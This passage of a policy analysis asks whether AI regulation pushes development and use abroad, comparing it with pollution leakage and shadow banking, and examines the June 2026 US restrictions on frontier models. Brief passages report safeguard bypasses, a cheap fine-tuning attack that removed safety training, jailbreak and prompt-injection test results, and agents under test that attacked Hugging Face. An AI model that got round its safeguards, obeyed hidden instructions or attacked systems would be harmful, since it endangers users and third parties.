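The theoretical model contains no data about real companies. The proofs cover one general developer and one specialist, but real specialists can often choose among several AI models. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that such competition could reduce backfiring, because specialists would prefer suppliers that had already invested in safety. The theoretical model also treats safety as a single quantity, so either firm's safety work can replace the other's. A medical software company can check how well an AI model summarizes doctors' notes, but it can't easily find weaknesses hidden in the general AI model. If the general developer stopped looking for those weaknesses, the loss of safety could be greater than the theoretical model predicts.

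In Tsoy's model of a language-model provider and its business customers, by contrast, a minimum safety standard never reduces investment. Whether a standard backfires therefore depends on the modeling assumptions as well as on the basic relationship between the firms.

Laufer and colleagues give a real example from online services in the 1990s. A court held Prodigy liable for harmful posts because it moderated content, while CompuServe escaped liability because it did not. Congress passed Section 230 partly out of concern that other services would stop moderating. The case shows that a poorly aimed rule can discourage safety work. But the rule discouraged moderation by attaching liability to it, not by shifting the work to another company.

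Current frontier laws mostly avoid the arrangement that backfires. CSIS notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, and in the model, a rule for the general developer alone never backfires. The EU AI Act covers both developers and application builders. If the EU postpones its high-risk duties as the Commission proposed, the duties for general-purpose models will apply alone for a while, which also would not backfire in the model. The risk of backfiring would be greater if Congress overrode the state frontier laws and left only weak rules for particular uses of AI.

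In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while asking nothing of their suppliers. He stresses that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

### Regulating application builders directly

Application builders can make a model more dangerous, so leaving them out of the rules also carries risk. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain that a builder may improve a model's abilities or weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident. The original developer can't foresee every change, but builders often know too little about the original model to judge the effects of their own changes. There are also many builders around the world, from individuals to large corporations.

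Regulating every company that adapts a model would also multiply costs. In a hypothetical case, 5,000 companies adapt the same model and each spends €50,000 checking a safeguard, for a total of €250 million. If the original developer could do a better check once for €5 million, regulating all 5,000 would cost 50 times as much and provide less safety. This comparison works only for flaws that all 5,000 products share, because the original developer can't check, for example, how a hospital's version handles drug names that only that hospital uses.

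Builders also face earlier laws. In the EU, the GDPR applies if they adapt a model using personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for digital products. These laws accumulate in the way critics describe, and they affect companies much smaller than the frontier labs. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models add little to this burden because, according to Williams and colleagues, the EU's AI Office expects them to cover very few builders.

 

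Rules on how people use AI can reach even further. Ball and Ramakrishnan analyze HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered in 2025. It defined an AI-assisted "decision" so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such a rule would lead some businesses to drop AI tools altogether. It would move risk to a less scrutinized place only if businesses instead switched to tools that nobody is likely to notice, as some might.

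Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone, then requiring original developers to limit the dangers of later changes. Governments would regulate builders directly only where builders could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order keeps most small companies out of the rules and avoids the arrangement that backfires in the model of Laufer and colleagues. But an original developer that has to prevent misuse may forbid harmless changes too. Builders who need those changes could turn to open-weight models, which their developers have less control over.

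### Models that stay inside the lab

Some duties begin only when a lab releases a model. If these duties delay the release, the lab can still use the finished model internally. Suppose a lab completes a better model every six months and normally releases it after two months of testing. Its staff then have a better model than the public for two months out of every six. If release rules add another two months, that becomes four months out of six, and the lab can use the model during the extra time to write code and do research for its successor.

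Counting developers would miss this shift, because the work stays with a company that regulators watch closely. Total risk could rise or fall. Longer testing can protect the public from a dangerous flaw, but a model can also do harm before release, as when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face.

A duty to publish a report with each new model is unlikely to cause much delay, but direct government intervention can cause more. After the US government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company temporarily withdrew them from everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, Fast Company Middle East reports. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Neither source measures how much the labs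 used the affected models internally. But if release rules are keeping capable models inside labs, these interventions are more likely to be the cause than the state disclosure laws.

The main laws differ in how they treat a model that a lab keeps to itself:

| Duty | What brings it into effect | Does it cover a model in internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| California's transparency report | Release of a new frontier model | No |
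| Summaries of internal-use risk in California, New York and Illinois | Being a large frontier developer | Yes |
| Illinois's annual audit | Being a large frontier developer | Yes, where the developer's safety framework does |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Mainly placing a model on the market | Often not before release |
| EU duties for AI systems | Depends on the system and its use | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
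| Federal pre-release access, voluntary | A planned release | Only while the government is examining it |

The EU's position is the least clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A lab could argue that this exclusion covers a model that only helps its researchers. But Ansari cites legal research concluding that the Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to AI systems that companies use internally. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out in detail how to apply the Act's duties to a model's everyday use.

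Legislators can avoid much of the problem by tying duties to training or to the company instead of to release. A compute threshold works well because a developer knows before training whether it will cross it. A threshold based on the number of users does not cover a model that has no outside users. Company-wide duties also depend less on what counts as a "new" model. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this question because developers can make models by adjusting and combining existing ones.

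The three state laws follow this approach for large developers but not for smaller ones. A company with $80 million in revenue could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and use it only for internal research. In California it would still have to report critical safety incidents and respect the law's whistleblower protections, but it would not have to publish anything about the model or send the state a summary of the risks from using it.

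## How far pollution and lending moved when rules tightened

Economists have measured how much activity moves when rules tighten on pollution and lending, which have both been regulated for longer than AI. Strict pollution rules can send factories abroad, and strict bank rules can send loans to lenders that bank regulators don't supervise. Some activity moved in both cases, but the amount varied greatly by product.

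### Pollution havens and the leakage rate

According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules in rich countries lead companies to move their dirtiest production to poorer countries with weaker rules. Climate economists call the replacement rate, m, the leakage rate. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and 15 of them reappear abroad, leakage is 15% and the world emits 85 tonnes less. Leakage above 100% would mean the policy had raised global emissions. The rate can also be negative, for example if clean technology developed under the rules spreads to countries without such rules.

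A carbon price can raise emissions abroad even if no factory moves. It reduces demand for coal and oil in the country that imposes it, which lowers the world price of these fuels, so other countries burn more.

Most estimates come from models that predict a policy's effects. Branger and Quirion reviewed 25 modeling studies in 2014 and found that leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, averaging 14%. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed studies of schemes in which a government caps total emissions and companies trade permits. The predictions ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models, many of which cover only fuels or a single polluting industry.

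Chen and colleagues also collected studies of what happened after real schemes began, and these found less movement than the models predict:

| What could move | What researchers observed |
|---|---|
| Trade in goods | No significant change |
| Electricity generation, to US states outside a scheme | A small rise in coal power; a larger but uncertain rise in other power, mainly gas |
| Emissions, to another plant of the same company | No significant change overall, but some movement in China's pilot schemes |
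| Investment | A significant shift to places without a scheme |

Industries moved little in the early years partly because the EU gave vulnerable ones most of their permits for free, so the scheme cost them little. A company that has already built a steelworks is also unlikely to abandon it, but it can build the next one elsewhere. The shift in investment was larger in industries that need less capital and can relocate easily. Many models leave out this shift because they treat capital as unable to move. A lack of movement in the first few years therefore doesn't prove that a rule has no effect on location.

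The carbon price explained surprisingly little. Investment moved away from China's pilot schemes even though permits cost only about $5 per tonne. The number of countries taking part mattered more. In the models, leakage fell by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions a scheme covered.

In some models, a scheme that exempts firms below a certain size can shift production within a country to exempt firms that pollute more. This resembles the incentive for AI developers to stay below a threshold.

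### Why early studies found little

Early studies often compared places with strict rules to places with lenient ones. Such comparisons can hide losses, as in the research on new firms, because governments tend to tighten rules where an industry is already growing.

Total trade figures can also hide shifts between industries. *Do environmental policies affect global value chains?*, an OECD study of trade during the 1990s and 2000s, found that stricter environmental policies had no significant effect on a country's overall trade in manufactured goods. But the country lost some of its advantage in dirty industries and gained some in cleaner ones. Both effects were notably smaller than those of trade liberalization.

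Better methods do not always reveal more displacement. Saleem and Gozgor (2025), in *Pollution havens or competitive advantage?*, examined South Asia's exports to the mostly rich countries of the OECD, where pollution havens were likely to show up. South Asian countries had become more competitive in several polluting industries, which could suggest that dirty production had moved there, but more rigorous tests on industry-level data led Saleem and Gozgor to reject that explanation. In a 2026 ProMarket article, they attribute the change at least as much to other forces, such as shifts in demand and improvements in what South Asian firms can make. They describe the wider evidence on pollution havens as mixed, with effects that are often small and vary by industry.

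Their result is a reason for caution in the AI debate, because growth in a lightly regulated country does not by itself show that stricter rules elsewhere caused it.

Battery recycling is a much clearer case of displacement. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that airborne lead then fell sharply near the affected US plants, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and Mexican recycling plants increased production. Birth outcomes worsened within two miles of those plants.

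Used batteries are easy to truck across the border, and recycled lead is much the same wherever it comes from. Lead also does more harm where filters are poor and more families live nearby, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whether it is emitted in Texas or Mexico. A leakage rate for lead would therefore measure how much pollution had moved but not how much harm it did.

### How border charges limit leakage

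A border charge makes importers pay roughly what domestic producers pay for carbon. Suppose the EU's carbon price is €80 per tonne and making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide. An EU steelmaker that has to buy all its permits pays €160 per tonne of steel. Without a border charge, a competitor in a country with no carbon price pays nothing. Under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, the importer of the competitor's steel would also owe €160, less any carbon price already paid abroad. Moving the steelworks out of Europe would then save no carbon costs on steel sold in Europe.

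The border charge leaves several gaps. If it covers steel but not machinery, a manufacturer can avoid it by importing finished machines. Officials may have to estimate a foreign plant's emissions from standard values, which undercharges the dirtiest plants. European producers still pay more than their rivals when they sell outside Europe, and the charge doesn't stop fuel from becoming cheaper elsewhere. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges reduced leakage by about 8 percentage points but did not eliminate it.

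The EU AI Act has a similar effect without charging a fee. Its duties apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. A lab that moved its training from Paris to Dubai would still have to provide the same documentation if it sold the model in France. The Act has its own gap, because anyone can download open weights without a border check.

### Mortgage lenders outside the bank rules

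After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators made banks hold more capital, which is owners' money that can absorb losses. These rules did not apply to shadow banks, which are lenders that take no deposits. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017) reports that shadow banks made about 30% of new US home loans in 2007 and 50% in 2015. Their share of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves people with weaker credit, rose from about 45% to 75%.

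To test whether regulation caused this growth, Buchak and colleagues compared counties whose banks faced different burdens:

1. They identified four pressures on banks: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past lending, and the closure of a regulator known for being lenient.
2. They calculated each county's exposure from its banks' lending in 2008. For example, if a bank with 60% of a county's bank mortgages later raised its capital ratio by 10 points and the other banks made no change, the county's exposure was 6 points.
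3. They checked whether shadow banks gained more in counties with higher exposure.

Shadow banks' share of lending grew more in counties that were more exposed to each of the four pressures. One standard deviation more exposure went with an extra 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points of growth, depending on the pressure, compared with average growth of about 20 points. The timing also fits, because the share in the most exposed counties jumped in 2011, when the lenient regulator closed, and in 2013, when the rule on collecting payments became final.

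A comparison between counties can't show how much regulation contributed to the shadow banks' national growth, because it misses anything that affected every county equally. Buchak and colleagues estimated the total effect with a model in which borrowers choose a lender by interest rate and convenience. In the model, regulation accounted for about 60% of the growth and better online technology for about 30%. Of the 20 points the shadow banks gained, about 12 would come from regulation and 6 from technology.

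The 60% is less certain than the county results. The model attributes to regulation whatever part of banks' lost business interest rates and convenience can't explain, and it assumes that the quality of banks' service stayed the same relative to that of ordinary shadow banks. If banks lent less because heavy losses had made them cautious, the model could attribute some of that decline to regulation. Buchak and colleagues also treat lawsuits as part of the regulatory burden, although repealing rules would not have ended lawsuits over past misconduct.

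The main effect of the rules was probably to make banks turn down loans they would otherwise have made. Lower prices do not seem to have been the main reason borrowers went to shadow banks. Ordinary shadow banks charged only about 0.03 percentage points less than banks, or $90 a year on a $300,000 loan. Online lenders charged more than banks, and customers apparently paid for the convenience. A limit on how much a company can do may therefore displace more activity than a duty that slightly raises its costs.

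Market share also does not determine the replacement rate, m. Suppose banks make 70 loans and shadow banks make 30. If banks cut back to 50 and shadow banks grow to 50, shadow banks have replaced all 20 lost loans and m is 1. If banks instead cut back to 40 and shadow banks grow to 40, shadow banks' share is also 50%, but they have replaced only 10 of the 30 lost loans and m is 0.33. Buchak and colleagues found that shadow banks only partly filled the gaps, which implies m was below 1.

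Shadow banks could grow quickly because they did not need deposits. They sold nearly all their loans soon after making them, often to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that dominate the market. By 2015, nearly 80% of the online lenders' loans had some form of government guarantee. In *Bank Balance Sheet Capacity and the Limits of Shadow Banks* (2018), the same economists found that shadow banks replaced banks in loans that are easy to resell but struggled with loans the lender has to keep.

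### Whether the moved lending was riskier

Among mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, those from shadow banks were only slightly riskier than those from traditional banks. The share of borrowers who fell at least 60 days behind within two years was about 0.02 percentage points higher. But these loans had to meet the buyers' standards whoever made them, so the result is a poor guide to lending without such standards.

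Corporate lending is a better test. In 2013 US regulators issued guidance that discouraged banks from making the riskiest loans to heavily indebted companies. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that large, closely supervised banks cut back only after regulators clarified what they wanted, and that lending moved to nonbanks. They did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks afterward, possibly to fund the new loans, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks in a less visible form.

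Borrowers can also behave differently after they change lenders. PYMNTS's *OCC Rule Shift Raises Leveraged Lending Risk for Banks and Nonbanks* describes research finding that companies that borrowed from nonbanks spent more on acquisitions and expansion soon afterward and became riskier. Two of the agencies that issued the guidance withdrew it in December 2025 and acknowledged that it had pushed a lot of lending out of banks.

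In *When Regulation Reshapes Markets*, Bowman (2026), who oversees bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, argues for easing the capital rules. She reports that banks' share of corporate lending fell from 48% in 2015 to 29% in 2025, and blames rules she considers too strict for the risk involved. Under a 10% capital requirement, a bank needs $10 million of its own money for a $100 million corporate loan that counts in full. The Fed has proposed counting only 65% of a loan to a financially strong company, which would lower the amount to $6.5 million.

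Regulation probably doesn't fully explain the shift of lending to nonbanks. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019) cites a study in which nonbanks' share of funding for large corporate loans rose from about 20% in 1992 to 70% in 2014. Much of that period came before the post-crisis rules, although the study also found that capital requirements played an important part.

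Bowman accepts that some risky loans are better outside banks. Bank depositors can demand their money at any time, whereas many private credit funds lend money that investors have agreed to leave in place for years. A loan can therefore pose less danger to the financial system after it moves from a bank to a fund. That benefit is smaller if banks lend heavily to the funds, or if the funds let investors withdraw early, as some do.

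### Conditions for large displacement

Four conditions help to predict how much activity will move. AI development, meaning the training of new models, meets them less well than AI use does:

| Condition | Evidence from pollution and lending | AI development | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production can move easily | Investment moved more in industries that need little capital | Medium: developers can rent computing power abroad, but data centers, chips and experts are harder to move | High: a user can switch models in minutes |
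| A close substitute exists | Shadow banks replaced banks in loans that are easy to resell | Medium: many models can do routine work, fewer can do the hardest | High for routine tasks |
| The mover can sell without complying | Shadow banks kept their US customers without following bank rules | Low if the lab wants EU customers | Medium: the law may still apply, but violations are hard to detect |
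| The rule makes a large difference to costs or output | Capital rules led banks to refuse loans; carbon prices had no clear effect on leakage | Low for reports and audits; high for bans and long delays | Low for most users; high for small firms with high-risk uses |

These ratings are judgments, and the evidence is weakest for the last condition. Investment left China's pilot carbon schemes even though the carbon price was very low, so investment can move without a large cost difference.

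Disclosure laws should therefore push little frontier development elsewhere. A large lab that spends about 1% of its training budget on compliance would save little by leaving, and it would still have to meet the EU's obligations if it sold there. But labs could leave too slowly for a short study to detect, by building their next data center abroad while keeping the old one running.

AI use can move much faster. Suppose an office worker has to fill in a two-page form before using an approved chatbot. The worker can open an unapproved one on a phone that same afternoon and produce nearly the same document. The employer's legal duties don't change, but its breach of them may go unnoticed. This kind of displacement depends more on how inconvenient the approved tool is than on the number of rules, so a government could reduce it by simplifying the form without weakening the safety requirements.

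The comparison with factories and banks fails in several ways. A plant in Mexico can recycle a Texas battery only if the battery is shipped there, and a lender needs new money for every loan. But a developer that releases a model's weights can supply any number of users, and if it leaves, use at home need not fall. For AI use, m could therefore exceed 1, which is rare in estimates of carbon leakage.

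The mortgage lenders that moved also had an unusual advantage because they could sell their loans to government-backed buyers. An AI developer that moved would have to find its own investors, chips and customers, so the mortgage figures are more likely to overstate than understate how much AI development would move.

AI also has no unit of harm like a tonne of carbon dioxide. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for computing power but concedes that "compute is not harm". Two training runs of the same size could produce a harmless translation tool and a model that helps people build weapons. If only one of those runs moved, m would be the same regardless of which one it was.

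Measurement is also harder for AI. US law requires most mortgage lenders to report their loans whether or not they are banks, so Buchak and colleagues could see both the loans banks stopped making and those shadow banks added. Even the Federal Reserve lacks data this detailed on corporate lending. Bowman notes that its reports group hedge funds, private credit funds and several other kinds of borrower under a single code, and the Fed plans to collect more data from the largest banks. The nearest equivalent for AI may be cloud companies' records, which Christoph notes already track each chip's use by the hour. Those records would show a training project moving from one cloud region to another, but not a downloaded model running on a company's own computers.

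## Foreign developers and open-weight models

Critics who say that regulation drives AI offshore can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence. Developers might move abroad, foreign rivals might grow while regulated labs slow down, or users might switch to foreign or open-weight models without any developer moving.

| Event | Example | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer relocates | A US lab moves its training to a country with lighter rules | Predictions and threats, but no well-documented case among frontier labs |
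| A foreign rival grows | Chinese labs gain customers and improve their models | Strong evidence of growth, weak evidence that regulation caused it |
| Users switch | A company replaces a US model with a downloaded Chinese one | Several named cases, mostly to cut costs |

### Why frontier labs have not moved

Nussbaum (2023) made an early version of the relocation argument in *Offshore*, where he compared future AI companies to money launderers. In his example, a firm wants to swing a neighboring country's election with false stories. It sets up a holding company in Bermuda, licenses a model from Ireland and rents a data center in Brazil, so that no single country's rules cover the whole operation. He also noted that shipowners register their vessels in Panama and Liberia to avoid costly safety rules, although ships are much easier to track than software.

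The essay makes a prediction. Its only example from the AI industry is OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy, where the company left a market but did not move its development. The comparison with ships also partly weakens its argument, because ports can inspect foreign ships, just as the EU can apply its AI Act to models trained abroad.

Large training runs also need a lot of hardware. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China about 15%. A lab that left both countries would have to compete with everyone else for the remaining tenth. Companies that adapt small models could move more easily.

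In 2023 Sam Altman warned that OpenAI might leave the EU over its AI rules, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. Three years later OpenAI still sells there, and it disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. This doesn't rule out a more gradual move, such as a lab choosing a foreign site for its next data center.

### Arbitrage, fragmentation and clubs of countries

Governments can make relocation less attractive, but doing so creates other problems. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe a competition on two levels. Governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property law to promote national interests, while companies respond strategically and sometimes try to capture the rules. Both must weigh the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which each market has different requirements.

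Suppose country A requires an audit of every model trained on its soil. A lab can avoid the audit by training in country B and still sell its model in A. Country A can prevent this by making the audit a condition of market access, so that it applies to every model sold there, wherever it was trained. But if B and C do the same, a lab that sells in all three countries needs three audits. The three countries could prevent both avoidance and duplicate audits among themselves by agreeing to accept one another's audits.

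Lancieri and colleagues expect some clubs of this kind to form among countries with similar interests, but they expect conflicting interests and high stakes to hinder wider agreement and push countries toward isolationism. They draw on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. Their framework explains why companies and governments might act this way, but not how much AI work would move.

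Recent bills in the US Congress take an isolationist approach. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes one that would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or software built on them. The Senate's defense bill would ban the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others, as well as models substantially derived from them, so that a supplier could not sell it a renamed, modified copy. Neither proposal was law in October 2026, and private US companies could still use Chinese open-weight models. But Zhou expects that companies with government customers may become cautious about using them.

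### Which duties reach a foreign developer

A Chinese lab that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has the same basic duties as a French one, but must also appoint a representative in the EU. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source license doesn't have to appoint a representative, keep technical documentation or give information to the firms that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

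Some developers try to keep their models out of certain jurisdictions through licensing. Tencent's license for several of its Hunyuan open-weight models excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, that company takes on the model provider's duties. A company is therefore still responsible for those duties, but it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

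The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois have no general exemption for foreign companies. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so it could qualify as a large frontier developer if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and did business in those states.

Compute thresholds may exclude more Chinese models from regulation than territorial limits on the law do. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, the base for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active for each token. At the usual estimate of six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 3% of California's threshold. Newer Chinese models may be larger.

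A developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. Regulators can fine a developer that has money or business within their reach, and they may be able to make a website take down the files, but existing copies keep working. A US cloud company that runs a Chinese model for customers is not a frontier developer under the state laws, because it didn't train the model. Other laws can apply to the finished product. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, under which companies that deploy modified models can be liable for harm.

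Some of the most dangerous changes to a model can cost very little. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples for under 20 cents. Changes this small fall far below the threshold at which the EU treats whoever makes them as a new provider. The same experiment succeeded on a closed OpenAI model through the company's own customization service. The provider of a closed model can at least watch for such attempts and close the account, but nobody can do either with a downloaded copy.

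### China's own rules

A US lab would not escape regulation by moving to China. Since 2022, China has required companies to register many of the algorithms that recommend content to the public, and it added rules on AI-generated images, audio and video in January 2023. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose services to the public could influence opinion or mobilize people. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

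For these assessments, a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. Few Western laws set numerical targets like these.

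Much of this regulation has a different purpose from California's SB 53. The Chinese measures forbid content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", as well as discrimination, privacy violations and other harms. A model could meet these requirements and still help someone find software vulnerabilities. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in 2025, discusses misuse and loss of control, but it is guidance rather than law.

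The 2023 measures also don't apply to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover a Chinese lab's internal models or a copy of its weights in Texas. Chinese officials may know a lot about DeepSeek, but they can't see what someone in Texas does with its model, and US officials don't receive DeepSeek's filings. A Chinese open-weight model can therefore be regulated in China while its use elsewhere gets very little scrutiny.

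### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to the newest models from two leading American labs. This was a rare chance to see whether users would turn to less scrutinized alternatives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates for that company, and news reports supply those for OpenAI:

- June 2: President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary pre-release access, which Fortune (2026) reports could last up to 30 days.
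- June 9: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards.
- June 12: A government directive barred foreign nationals from both models, so Anthropic shut them off for everyone.
- June 25: Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. The preview began the next day.
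- June 26: The government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again.
- June 30: The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.
- July 9: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone.

The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

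Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because, in its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if the conclusion is right, an attacker could do the same work with a model that no US official could switch off, so suspending Fable did little to prevent this misuse.

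To end the suspension, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Next Web cautions that there is little evidence for two popular explanations of the episode. Anonymous sources linked the ban to fears about a Chinese group, and commentators rather than officials attributed the reversal to worries about foreign competition.

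OpenAI's case was less clear because the government made a request instead of issuing an order. The Decoder quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". About 20 organizations took part in the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

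Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, describes GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model released through a federal review. The White House rejected that description. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official points out that the June 2 order bars mandatory licensing and insists that companies alone decide when to release a model. But OpenAI had just watched its rival lose two products and might not have felt free to refuse a review.

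### What users did

OpenRouter, a service that lets customers reach models from dozens of labs through one connection, publishes some of the best public data on which models people use. It counts usage in tokens.

| Week beginning | Relation to the restrictions | Usage on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2025 | Six months before | Open-weight models process 31% of 5.4 trillion tokens |
| April 27, 2026 | Six weeks before | Start of an unbroken Chinese lead over US models |
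| June 8 to June 29 | During | Chinese models remain ahead |
| September 7 | Ten weeks after | Chinese models 61.2 trillion, US models 21.8 trillion, of 127 trillion |
| October 5 | Three months after | Chinese models 86.7 trillion, US models 19.0 trillion, of 172 trillion |
| November 23 | Nearly five months after | Open-weight models process 78% of 250 trillion tokens |

The open-weight shares come from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and the October figures come from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026). In September, the Chinese models had been ahead for 20 weeks in a row, so the run must have started in the week of April 27. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported a 30-week run in late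 November, which gives the same starting date.

The Chinese lead therefore began about six weeks before the ban on Anthropic's models, so the restrictions could have increased it but can't have started it. The national totals leave over a third of all tokens unassigned in September and October, possibly because they count only the most popular models, so the order of the two countries is more reliable than their exact shares. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, since US companies such as Reflection AI also release weights.

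The data don't show customers abandoning closed models in large numbers. In December 2025, closed models processed about 3.7 trillion tokens a week (69% of the 5.4 trillion total). Nearly a year later, they processed about 55 trillion a week (22% of 250 trillion), almost 15 times as many. Open-weight use grew more than a hundredfold over the same period, from 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion. Some customers surely switched, but most of the shift in shares could have come from new work that went to open models from the start.

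OpenRouter acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market". Its customers can compare many models side by side, so they may care more about price than a hospital with a yearly contract does. Its data also leave out people who use a lab's own app or run a downloaded model on their own computers. Total open-weight use could be higher or lower than these shares suggest.

### Price and other explanations

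Price explains the growth of open-weight models much better than regulation does. In November, closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter but only about a quarter of the tokens, so they cost about eight times as much per token as open-weight models, on average. By contrast, passing all of a frontier lab's compliance costs on to customers would raise prices by about 1% at most, even under the generous assumption made earlier that those costs equal 1.2% of its training budget.

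AI use also shifted toward software agents, whose share of tokens on OpenRouter grew from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. Agents call a model repeatedly to finish one task and reread their earlier work each time. The average request from an agent in October carried about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a person, so small differences in price add up quickly. At the start of 2026, only a few labs had models good enough for this work, but open-weight models became good enough during the year.

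Companies that switched to Chinese models cited lower costs. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, summarizes CNBC's reporting that the start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to reduce costs. Coinbase and Shopify had adopted Chinese open-weight models to save money and add features. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, likewise describes the rival to US frontier models as a "cheaper, open alternative". Kitson also relays the argument that the June restrictions slowed American labs just as China was catching up.

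The restrictions were a weak test of displacement. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, so no customers had to give it up. Many customers who wanted a replacement probably chose another closed American model. A better test would compare customers who had used Fable 5 with similar customers who had not, and check whether the first group used open-weight models more in late June and continued to after July 1. Price could still affect the results, because Anthropic began charging subscribers extra for Fable 5 after July 7.

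An access ban is also different from a compliance burden, so even a rush to Chinese models would have been weak evidence about the effect of reporting duties. The ban was a single decision under export-control law, not the result of accumulated rules, and repealing SB 53 would not have prevented it.

The ban could still have lasting effects on customers outside the United States. A German company learned that Washington could cut off its access overnight. Nobody can cut off its access to weights stored on its own servers, so it might now keep an open-weight model as a backup, even if that model costs more to run. The OpenRouter totals can't show whether this is happening, because they don't separate foreign customers from American ones.

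### Are less scrutinized developers riskier?

The clearest official evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given, such as instructions to steal a user's login details.

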